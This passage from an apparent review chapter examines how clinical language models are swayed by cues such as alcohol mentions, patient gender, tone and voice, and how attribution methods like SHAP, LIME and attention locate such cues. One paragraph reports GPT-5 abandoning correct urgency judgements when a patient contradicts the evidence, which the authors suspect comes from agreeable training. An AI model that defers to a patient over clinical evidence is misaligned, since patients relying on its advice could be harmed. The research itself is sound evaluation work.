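### Alcohol, smoking and false findings of drug use

Sakib and colleagues applied this kind of test to social-history notes in 2025, using the MIMIC part of the Social History Annotation Corpus. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of notes recording no drug use for which a model still reported current or past use. They compared this rate in notes that record alcohol use and notes that don't, then deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the models again.

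| Model | Notes recording alcohol use | Same notes, alcohol mentions deleted | Notes recording no alcohol use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66% | 55% | 29% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on such notes | 32% | 27% | 12% |
| Med42-70B (a medical Llama), three examples | 67% | 53% | 16% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 63% | 52% | 47% |

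Deleting the mentions of alcohol reduced every model's false positive rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. For Llama 70B with instructions only, the percentages match a fall from 96 to 80 errors on 145 notes. This fall would be significant by McNemar's test unless the deletion changed more than about 55 of the 145 answers. Together with the reductions in the other models, it is good evidence that mentions of alcohol cause some of the false positives.

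But deleting the mentions of alcohol from both groups of notes narrowed Llama 70B's gap between them only from 37 points to 30, so most of the gap seems to come from other differences between the notes. For example, notes for patients who don't drink may often include a phrase such as "denies alcohol, tobacco and drugs", which explicitly rules out drug use, while a drinker's note may not mention drugs at all. Comparing the groups without editing the notes would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the word "alcohol".

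Smoking had a similar but weaker effect. Llama 70B's false positive rate was 61% on smokers' notes and 30% on the others. Deleting mentions of smoking from the smokers' notes lowered their rate to 57%, while deleting mentions of alcohol instead lowered it to 55%.

Sakib and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. They gave Llama 70B up to eight worked examples, warned it never to infer one behaviour from another, or asked it to write out its reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*).

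| Prompt for Llama 70B | Notes recording alcohol use | Notes recording no alcohol use | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Three examples | 48% | 12% | 37 |
| Up to eight examples | 46% | 11% | 35 |
| Warning | 41% | 5% | 35 |
| Chain of thought | 34% | 7% | 27 |

All of the prompts reduced false findings, and the chain-of-thought prompt reduced them most. It also worked well for Qwen-72B, whose rate on notes recording alcohol use fell from 63% to 29%. The warning barely helped the medical model, whose rate fell from 67% to 63%. For Llama 70B, most of the prompts lowered the rate by similar amounts in both groups and barely narrowed the gap. They may have made the model less likely to report drug use in general, without making it much less sensitive to mentions of alcohol. A model that never reported drug use would have a false positive rate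 of zero, so a developer would also need to know how many real cases each prompt caused the model to miss, which the study does not report.

The same study found differences between men and women. On notes recording alcohol use, Llama 70B, given instructions but no examples, had a false positive rate of 71% for men and 54% for women. With three examples, the rates were 53% and 37%, and for the fine-tuned Llama 8B they were 37% and 22%. Qwen-72B had a higher rate for women (68%) than for men (61%). Judging from the percentages, there were only 41 women and 104 men, so the 17-point difference for Llama 70B without examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 35 points.

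These were also different patients with different notes. The men's notes might have contained more of whatever else misleads the models, which could have produced the gap even if the models ignored gender. To find out whether gender itself matters, a tester has to change only the gender in a patient's note.

### Early tests of age, gender and ethnicity

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, made such changes in hospital admission notes. They tested three classifiers based on BERT, which predicted whether a patient would die in hospital and which diagnoses the patient would have at discharge. The classifiers had the same architecture and the same labelled training data, and differed in the texts they had learned from beforehand. For each of 9,829 test notes, the researchers created versions with different ages, genders and ethnicities, then averaged the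 predicted probabilities for each version.

BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.84 for both tasks. But BioBERT predicted nearly the same risk of death at every age up to 90, while CORe's predicted risk rose with age, closely matching the training data. PubMedBERT, which had the highest AUC, was most affected by gender and ethnicity. BioBERT and CORe predicted many diagnoses less often when a note described the patient as African American, which could lead doctors to order fewer tests.

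Some patterns made no medical sense. The models predicted a higher risk of heart-rhythm problems at age 73 than at 74, probably because they treated the two ages as unrelated words. All three predicted a lower risk of death when the note described the patient as transgender, although the training data contained only seven such patients. The effect was small (in PubMedBERT, from about 0.33 for men and women to 0.326). But an average effect can be small even when individual predictions change more, because a rise for one patient cancels a fall for another.

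van Aken and colleagues chose not to label the changes as right or wrong. Age really does affect the risk of death, and men have fewer urinary tract infections than women, so a model that predicts outcomes should react to both to some extent. Their test shows how a model behaves and leaves doctors to judge whether that behaviour is reasonable.

### One gender word in the prompt

The case against using gender is stronger when the task is to read a diagnosis from a record. Sakib and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper that is mainly about a method for correcting such errors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, several hundred discharge summaries for each of 16 diseases and asked whether the patient had the disease. They ran every summary once with each gender, which they stated in the prompt after the words "The patient is a".

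| Disease | Summaries | Answer differed by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| Depression | 582 | 29.6% |
| Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

The rate across all 16 diseases was 25.1%. If the correct answer is the same for both genders, at least one answer in each differing pair was wrong, so at least 27% of all the answers for hypertension were wrong.

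Sakib and colleagues treat gender as irrelevant to all 16 diseases, which is debatable for hypertension because it is more common in men than in women until late middle age. The prompt also told the model to consider "implicit clinical indicators" as well as explicit mentions, which encourages it to estimate. But a real difference in risk could justify only a few of the changes. Suppose being male raised the odds of hypertension by 30%. A model that answered "yes" above a probability of 50% should then change its answer only when a woman with the same summary would have a probability between 43% and 50%. Half the summaries are very unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. A developer could resolve the question by repeating the test on summaries that state the diagnosis outright, where gender adds no information about it.

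A more serious problem is that the researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the summary. Discharge summaries usually reveal the patient's gender through pronouns and phrases such as "58-year-old man", so in one version of each pair the prompt probably contradicted the summary. The model may have reacted partly to this contradiction, for example by treating the summary as another patient's. Changing the gender in both places would separate the effect of gender from the effect of the contradiction.

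The study also compared the male and female versions only with each other, not with a harmless rewording. Rephrasing the whole prompt lowered the overall rate from 25.1% to 21.2%, so the exact figures depend on the wording. The results are good evidence that this small model gives unreliable answers, but weaker evidence that it associates particular diseases with men or women.

Newer and larger models may behave differently. Young and Matthews tested 17 LLMs in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain, and either stated the patient's race and sex or signaled them through the patient's name. They compared each patient with a White man in the same case, using the same random seed to remove much of the random variation. Of 1,386 comparisons, about 69 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if there were no real effects and the tests were independent. None remained significant after they corrected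 for this.

Pain ratings were nearly identical across groups. The opioid prescription results were less precise, and in the first part of the study, which used four models, a difference of about 20 percentage points between groups was still possible. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

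### Finding cues automatically

All of these tests began with a cue that someone already suspected. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, also automates the search for suspects. Its first two stages look for cues in the data, and the third tests whether a particular model uses them:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
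2. **Test the association.** The program runs every rule on 5,000 labelled examples. It keeps a rule only if the pattern is significantly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the association holds in a separate part of the data.
3. **Edit and measure.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different LLM, which does not see the original label, checks that the correct answer is the same. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The program then measures how far the model's probability for the associated label has dropped.

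A pattern counts as a cue that the model uses only if removing it lowers that probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs in MNLI, and the filters reduced them to ten. The largest effect came from removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences, which lowered the probability of "follows from" by 15 points.

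The strength of a cue's association with the label was a poor guide to whether a model used it. Both BERT and RoBERTa used simple negation words, which had an odds ratio of only 2.9. RoBERTa did not use three other patterns that BERT did, though their odds ratios were between 3.4 and 8.1. An auditor who ranked cues this way would have spent time on patterns that made no difference to RoBERTa.

Some negative results are less convincing than others. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, pairs a word like "always" in one sentence with a word like "never" in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model used it, but they had only 27 edited pairs to test. The average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which they tested on 421 pairs. The test probably had too little data to detect the effect. For film reviews, removing words such as "excellent"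 lowered the probability by less than one point, but this may be because the reviews contained plenty of other praise.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on general text (sentence pairs, film reviews and online comments), not on health text. UNMASK can find only cues that GPT-4o can express as a rule in code, which would be easy for "the note mentions alcohol" but hard for a hospital's writing style or a patient's anxious tone. Its edits also often remove several patterns at once, so each measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue. The check on the edits would need particular care in clinical notes, because an LLM that judges whether one everyday sentence follows from another may not notice that a rewrite has changed "denies chest pain" to "no chest pain recorded".

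## How a patient's wording changes the advice a language model gives

Patients with the same illness may sound alarmed, play down their symptoms, or make many typing errors. These differences in writing shouldn't change a model's advice unless they carry information about the illness. Tone runs through a whole message, so researchers testing its effect have to rewrite the message instead of deleting a word or two. Most doubts about these experiments arise because it is hard to be sure that the rewrite hasn't changed the medical facts.

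### Nine edits to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit to messages a patient might send to a doctor. They used 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4. Each cancer case had a summary of the patient's record and a message. The researchers left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer.

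An LLM, Llama-3-8B, made four of the edits. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or added colourful language ("wow", "really"). Simple programs made the other five. They changed the text to capitals or lower case, turned full stops into exclamation marks, inserted extra spaces, or altered about 3% of the characters to imitate typos.

Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers reran the original messages to measure how often the decisions changed without any edit, and subtracted those changes from the results. The table shows the remaining changes, in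 percentage points, for six of the edits.

| Edit | Self-management advice changed | Changed towards self-management | Visit advice changed | Changed away from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
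| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, changing self-management advice 12.9 percentage points more often than a rerun did. Extra spaces, capitals and lower case, which don't alter the meaning, each changed it about 6 points more often than a rerun. If the models react that much to any change in the text, tone accounts for only about 7 points of the effect of colourful language and 4 points of the effect of uncertain language. These estimates are rough, since the margin of error on the 12.9 figure runs from about 8 to 18.

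The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Judged against those answers, models wrongly switched to recommending self-management 5.9 points more often when the patient's message used colourful language. Overall accuracy did not change, so other errors, such as recommending unnecessary visits, must have become rarer.

When the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. This is limited evidence of bias because the women and men were different patients with different complaints, and only about 140 cases had a clinician's answer. Running each case several times through four models reduces random error in the answers but does not add patients. The researchers also removed gender from the messages and asked each model to guess it. The models' advice differed between patients they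 guessed were women and those they guessed were men, which suggests that something in the writing or the complaint affected the advice, besides the stated gender.

In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 exam cases, presented either as written or through a conversation with a simulated patient. Clinicians had written these cases, so the researchers left out the two tone edits. Each of the other seven edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format. When the cases were presented as written, changing the text to lower case lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, the same as swapping the patient's gender. Such different edits would be unlikely to have the same effect if the models were responding to what each one changed. The models may have partly memorised these questions, most of which are public, and any change to the wording may have removed that advantage.

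### Comparing models with human readers

People also react to how a patient writes, so a model's changes in advice are easier to interpret when compared with those of human readers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides answers from both. Its 800 texts consist of 100 patient messages in five versions each (the original, two gender edits and two tone edits) and 100 exam cases in three formats each. For each text, three medical students from a group of 36 answered the three questions, as did four models similar to those in the earlier study.

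The models were far more cautious than the students. They recommended tests or other resources for nearly everyone and almost never advised self-management, which the students advised about 37 percentage points more often.

Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that gender and tone affect models more than they affect people. They measured stability by the mutual information between a reader's answers before and after an edit. But mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answers, so it is low for any model that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that advises self-management in 3% of cases and never changes an answer after an edit would score 0.19 bits. A student who advises self-management in 40% of cases and changes 10% of all answers after an edit, equally in both directions, would score about 0.51 bits. By this measure the student is more stable, even though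 only the student changed any answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on self-management and resources, where the models' answers hardly varied.

When the students read a GPT-4 summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original exam case, they recommended over 30% more self-management and about 20% fewer tests and referrals. The same change barely affected the models. Their stability may not be a strength, because a careful reader should give different advice if the summary left out symptoms that the simulated doctor had not asked about.

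### Ten physicians and five models

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten physicians, who averaged 12 years of experience. GPT-4o made the gender and tone edits under milder instructions than in 2025, which allowed at most one or two emphatic or hedging words per sentence. Three physicians read each version of 671 cases, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority's answer for the original wording was treated as correct.

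On the original wording, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians had an advantage because each one's vote counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer. Different physicians read the edited versions and did not have this advantage, so physicians' scores would probably have fallen a little even if tone had no effect on them.

The researchers edited tone in only the two collections that contain messages from patients. The first three columns below show averages across those two collections. The last column covers all four edits, but only cases in which the physicians' majority advice did not change after the edit.

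| | Original wording, % correct | Colourful, % correct | Uncertain, % correct | Change where physicians' advice held, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 89.0 | 84.1 | 86.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.7 | 83.9 | 83.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4 | 70.5 | 71.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.3 | 64.2 | 63.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 78.4 | −1.3 |

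GPT-4o fell by 10 points under colourful language, while the physicians and Llama-3.3-70B each fell by 5, so not every model is more sensitive than doctors to every edit.

The last column is included because an edit may have changed the medical picture. If it had, physicians should have changed their advice too, and the researchers removed the cases where they did. The column therefore shows that models changed their answers in cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same. The +0.8 for physicians is not a separate finding, since keeping only cases where their majority advice held almost guarantees a figure near zero.

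For GPT-4o, the −3.6 combines a drop of less than 2 points for the gender edits and more than 5 for the tone edits. With colourful language, its accuracy in these cases fell by 3.0 points on self-management, 8.1 on visits and 5.2 on tests and referrals, an average of 5.4 points. That is a little over half of the ten-point drop across all cases. The full set also includes cases in which the physicians' majority answer changed, and a model that changed its answer with them would count as wrong.

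The majority opinion among three physicians on self-management changed in 59 of 223 cases (26%) when the patient's message used colourful language. It also changed in 23% of cases when only the patient's gender was different, so most of these changes probably reflect ordinary disagreement between groups of doctors.

DeepSeek-R1-32B's 14-point drop is weak evidence about tone, because the model seems to have reacted to almost any rewriting. On the question about visits, for example, it lost 21 points under colourful language and 23 when the patient's gender changed. It also did poorly on the original wording, where it was right 78% of the time across all the cases. Always giving the most common answer would be right about 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the question. MedGemma-27B was stable but scored only 74%, so its stability is little reason to prefer it.

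### Too little care and too much

The 2025 study of nine edits warned that changes in wording reduce care, while the 2026 physician comparison found that models recommend too much care. Both can be true because the studies measured different things. The 2025 study counted how often a model withdrew care it had recommended before the edit, but did not report how often an edit led the model to add care. The 2026 study compared the models' recommendations with the physicians' and counted both missed and unnecessary care.

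A model that recommends too many doctor visits on average can still stop recommending one to a patient who needs it when the patient's wording changes. If the model already recommends a visit to nearly everyone, its advice has little room to change in any other way. If it recommends a visit to 95 out of 100 patients, rewording their messages can add a recommendation for at most five patients but remove it for up to 95.

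The studies' results may differ because they asked the models for advice in different ways. In *MedPerturb* and the 2026 study, the models had to answer yes or no to each question. In the 2025 study of nine edits, they wrote a full reply to the patient, and another model extracted the decisions. The age of the models is probably not the reason, since *MedPerturb* used GPT-4 and both sizes of Llama 3, as the 2025 study had, but found that models recommended too much care.

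Two cases from the 2026 study show that the same kind of edit can lead models to recommend either more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a lunch that was "somewhat spicy". When the message contained a few more hedging words, all five models began to recommend a test or other resource, which the physicians thought unnecessary in both versions. Another patient, who was being treated for cancer, had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When the message mentioned "some difficulty swallowing", four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests, although the physicians recommended both.

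### Exam cases in a patient's voice

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold entire cases. They took 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and used a Gemini model to write three versions of each: one in a clinician's voice, one in which the patient talks about money and work, and one in which the patient talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose among four answers.

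Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the patient with money worries and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors. The models made 26% more errors with the patients' voices, for which the error rate averaged 46.2%, than with the clinician's, for which it was 36.5%. Every model was less accurate for both patients than for the clinician. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between voices was no smaller for them, at least within this range of sizes.

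The paper's main example is a 53-year-old shopkeeper with frontotemporal dementia, which the exam calls Pick's disease. Given the clinician's version of the case, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the version with metaphors, the shopkeeper says that he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom.

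The version about money makes this doubtful. In it, the shopkeeper says plainly that he "ain't seeing things", and the full text of the original exam question follows his account. The models still gave the same answers as for the version with metaphors: eight for Lewy body dementia, two for Pick's disease and one for Huntington's disease.

The clinician's version may have been easier. It uses the terms "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", where the original question describes a man who is rude to customers and has trouble managing his finances. Those terms point strongly to frontotemporal dementia, so they leave the model less to work out. If this happened often, the gap reflects both the help a model gets from clinical vocabulary and any harm from the patient's way of speaking. Testing the models on the original exam text as well would help to separate the two effects.

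The voices also differ in length and content. The patients' versions average 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinician's. They often omit the exact age, and most add some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether the gap disappeared in cases without these differences.

| Cases compared | Number of cases | Gap in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
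| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Each patient's version adds at most one relevant detail | 344 | 9.4 |
| Both patients' versions state the age | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both conditions hold | 106 | 6.5 |
| The version about money includes the whole original question | 84 | 6.8 |

The gap shrinks somewhat but does not disappear. In the two smallest groups, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 3 to 11 points. The last row is the most informative, because missing facts from the original question cannot explain a gap when the whole question is there. (It compares only the version about money with the clinician's.)

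The check on length is less convincing. The gap was nearly the same for the longer and shorter halves of the retellings, at 9.8 and 9.4 points, but even the shorter retellings were probably much longer than most of the clinician's versions. Length could still explain some of the gap, because irrelevant text can distract a model whatever voice it is written in.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. They set the Gemini model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0.25 for the clinician's voice and 0.90 for the patients'. The patients' versions may therefore be stranger or less orderly for reasons unrelated to the voice. They are also written in the first person, while the clinician's version is in the third. The study shows that these models do worse on the patients' versions, but not how much of the loss comes from the voice itself.

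### Whether a rewrite leaves the facts alone

Adding "very" to a description of pain makes the pain sound worse, and adding "some" before "difficulty swallowing" makes the problem sound milder. Changing the tone of a message can therefore change its medical information, even when the symptoms listed stay the same. A model that changes its advice because of such a word is not always wrong.

The 2025 study of nine edits relied on manual checks of the rewritten messages. The 2026 comparison used the physicians' own advice as a check, which is stronger but still imperfect. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that an unchanged yes or no does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit for both but consider one much more urgent.

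For the retold exam cases, a separate model checked that every original fact was still there, and three clinicians who reviewed 300 of the retellings found no omitted or altered facts. However, two LLM judges that had not written the retellings found medically relevant additions in 79% to 94% of the patients' versions, depending on the judge and the voice.

Language models wrote all the tone edits and retellings, so the anxious or poor patients in them may be caricatures. In one retelling, a shopkeeper says that the names of things hide from their tongue "like shy birds in a thicket", which few real shopkeepers would say. The clinicians rated the clinician's voice as the most realistic and the version with metaphors as the least, though they agreed poorly on the scores. The edits that simple programs made in 2025 avoid this problem, and they also changed the models' advice. This is evidence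 that the models are fragile in general, but it does not show how a model treats people who really write in a particular way. Testing that would require messages from real patients with comparable illnesses.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing edits with a matched paraphrase, but none of these studies did this for its tone edits, so some of the changes may come from rewording in general. The GPT-4o results are the best evidence for a specific effect of tone, because the tone edits lowered its accuracy about three times as much as the gender edits did in cases where the physicians' advice held. But the tone edits may have had a larger effect because they altered more words.

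### Newer models, and results that stayed the same

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2023 to 2025. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested four newer ones: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model. It used 240 cases, with only 40 for each of six kinds of edit.

To test the effect of emotional language, they scored how well each model extracted the medical facts, using an index that combines completeness, relevance and brevity. GPT-5's score fell by 39% and Qwen3-Max's by 20%, while DeepSeek's rose by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. Emotional wording evidently does not affect all strong models the same way. GPT-5's lower score does not necessarily mean that it missed symptoms, because a longer or less focused answer would also reduce the score.

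Judgements of urgency were much more stable. On rewritten cases, each of the four large models reversed 2 of the 39 judgements it had got right on the clean version, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reversed 21%, and a version of it with extra medical training reversed 29%.

A bad model can also have a low rate of change. A compressed version of Qwen3 reversed only about 3% of its urgency judgements, fewer than GPT-5, but its score for extracting facts from cluttered accounts was about a fifth of GPT-5's. Shen and colleagues argue that such a model is stable because it takes in too little of the text to react to it. A low rate of change is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, as MedGemma-27B's results also suggest.

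GPT-5 did worse when the patient contradicted the evidence, for example by denying drinking when liver tests pointed to alcohol. It abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, while DeepSeek abandoned 6%. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to the patient, but they did not test this. A denial is also a factual claim, so the result is more about how a model weighs conflicting evidence than how it responds to style.

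Tone may matter less in a conversation, where the model can ask questions. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into consultations with a simulated patient and tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the medical record the same and varied the patient's education, fluency, emotional tone and occupation. Emotional tone made little difference, but accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most, and poor fluency also reduced it.

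These differences may arise because simulated patients with little education give vaguer answers, which leave the model with fewer facts, rather than because the model reacts to style. Having to ask for the facts lowered every model's accuracy much more than the kind of patient did. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when the models read the complete record, and the best model reached only 42%.

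*SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test patient triage chatbots based on Claude, ChatGPT and MedGemma. In one encouraging example, the user was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed reduced fetal movement for a whole day. The chatbot called this an emergency and kept saying so over seven turns, even when the user cited contrary advice from her midwife. One conversation is not enough to tell how often a chatbot would keep to its advice, or whether it would have given the same first answer to a calmer or more hesitant message.

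## Using word scores and internal signals to find the cue

Editing tests require a suspected cue, such as alcohol, gender or an anxious tone. Developers who don't have one can look for it with *feature attribution* methods, which score each word in a note by its contribution to a single prediction. If they have access to the network's internal numbers, they can also check whether those contain information about, say, the patient's race.

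### Word scores for one sentence

Suppose a model for detecting drug use starts each score at −2. It adds 3 if the text mentions beer, wine or both, and another 3 if the text contains "heroin" but not "denies". The sentence "Drinks beer and wine, denies heroin" therefore scores 1. Read as log-odds, this score is a probability of 0.73, so the model wrongly reports drug use because of the alcohol.

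The simplest attribution method, *occlusion*, deletes one word at a time. Without "denies", the score rises from 1 to 4, so that word's contribution is −3. Deleting only "beer" or only "wine" changes nothing because the other word is still there, so each gets a contribution of zero, although deleting both would cut the probability to 0.12.

*SHAP* divides the score among the words using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It starts with an empty note, adds the words in random order, and records how much each one changes the score. A word's value is its average change over all possible orders. "Beer" adds 3 if it is added before "wine" and nothing if it is added after, so its average is 1.5. "Heroin" adds 3 if it is added before "denies" and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.5. The values of all the words add up to 3, the difference in score between the full sentence and an empty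 note. A real note has too many orders to try, so software estimates the averages.

*LIME* makes many copies of the note with random words missing and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and those amounts are the word scores. The fit usually gives more weight to copies that keep more of the note.

*Integrated gradients* uses the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. It starts with a blank text $b$, moves towards the real note $x$ in $m$ small steps, and measures at each step how fast the model's score $f$ responds to each word. The score of word $i$ is

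$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the example, the response to "beer" falls steadily from 3 to 0 as "wine" fades in, so its average is 1.5. Measuring the response only at the finished sentence would give zero, as occlusion does.

| Word | Occlusion | SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| beer | 0 | 1.5 |
| wine | 0 | 1.5 |
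| denies | −3 | −1.5 |
| heroin | 0 | 1.5 |

The last three methods agree here because the words interact only in pairs and the LIME fit gives every copy equal weight. They often disagree on real networks.

Even these scores do not identify the cause of the mistake, because one score per word cannot show that "denies" cancels "heroin". "Heroin" scores as high as "beer", but deleting "denies heroin" leaves the probability at 0.73, while deleting "beer and wine" corrects the answer.

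### The dispute over attention

Many text models have built-in word weights, called *attention*, which add up to 1 and determine how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the calculation. Researchers often read a heavily weighted word as a reason for the answer. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on healthcare text from 2018 to 2022 and found that attention was the most common technique for explaining models, used in eleven papers, compared with three each for LIME and SHAP.

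*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this interpretation on several kinds of text, including MIMIC hospital discharge summaries. One model detected diabetes and another distinguished acute from chronic anaemia. Both were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

If attention identifies the important words, it should rank them much as other methods do. For the two hospital tasks, the rank correlation between an LSTM's attention and gradient-based scores was only 0.38 to 0.47. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was 0.68 to 0.81. A likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before it applies attention, so the weight on a position also reflects the words around it.

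Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. One negative film review got the same prediction whether the attention was mainly on "waste" or on "was". Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably. They suspect that a few words in those summaries are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

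Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, after training, so there may be no single trained model that would produce them all. Finding a second possible explanation also doesn't prove the first one wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention mattered by training models with equal weights on every word. F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for diabetes and from 0.94 to 0.90 for anaemia. It barely changed for sorting news articles, so attention weights explain little about models trained on that task.

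They then gave different sets of weights to a simple model that considered each word separately. For diabetes, its F1 was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the original LSTM's attention weights, and 0.50 with weights from an LSTM trained to attend to different words. For anaemia, both LSTMs' weights gave an F1 of 0.93. Attention seems to have picked out useful words in the diabetes summaries, but the anaemia model's weights were one of several equally good sets.

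Neither result shows that attention is a reliable way to find a spurious cue. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why we should worry about whether attention is accurate when other methods exist specifically to score words.

### LIME on discharge summaries

Those other methods also have problems on long clinical notes. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median.

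They ran LIME on 20 test summaries and deleted the ten highest-scoring words from each, one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually lowered the model's confidence sharply. After three or four, further deletions made little difference. Deleting random words had a weaker effect. LIME had therefore found some words that the model relied on, but most of the ten mattered little.

Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most common of the 200 top-scoring items. Miok and colleagues consider these uninformative, and when they filtered them out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" ranked highest. But an auditor looking for spurious cues should keep the unfiltered list. Underscores in MIMIC mark places where the curators removed names and dates, and "Your" may come from standard instructions to patients. The model could be using either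 as a shortcut, or LIME's random sampling could have given them high scores by chance. Deleting only the underscores and running the model again would help show whether it relies on them.

LIME also scores "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" separately, although together they name one condition. A developer can avoid this by identifying medical phrases first and deleting each one as a unit.

LIME's scores also partly reflect how the model handles text that no clinician would write, because LIME fits its formula to the model's answers on copies with missing words. Miok and colleagues wrote a note about a woman with chest pain, and LIME made 500 incomplete copies of it. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that made almost no sense. This demonstration is weakened by the note itself, which was already unlike the kidney-stone summaries used in training.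 The paper also doesn't report the model's probability for the intact note.

### Planting a cue to test the explanation

It is hard to judge whether a word score is right without knowing what the model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by creating a shortcut themselves, adding artificial words to some film reviews and online comments and letting those words determine the label. Models trained on the altered data correctly classified nearly 100% of new examples containing the planted words, while models trained on the original data got 50% right. This showed that the first set of models used the planted words.

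The researchers then calculated what share of the highest-scoring words were planted. They checked the top word if one word indicated the label, and the top two if the label depended on the order of two words. The table shows this share for film reviews averaging 179 to 200 words.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient at the finished text | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
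| LIME with 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
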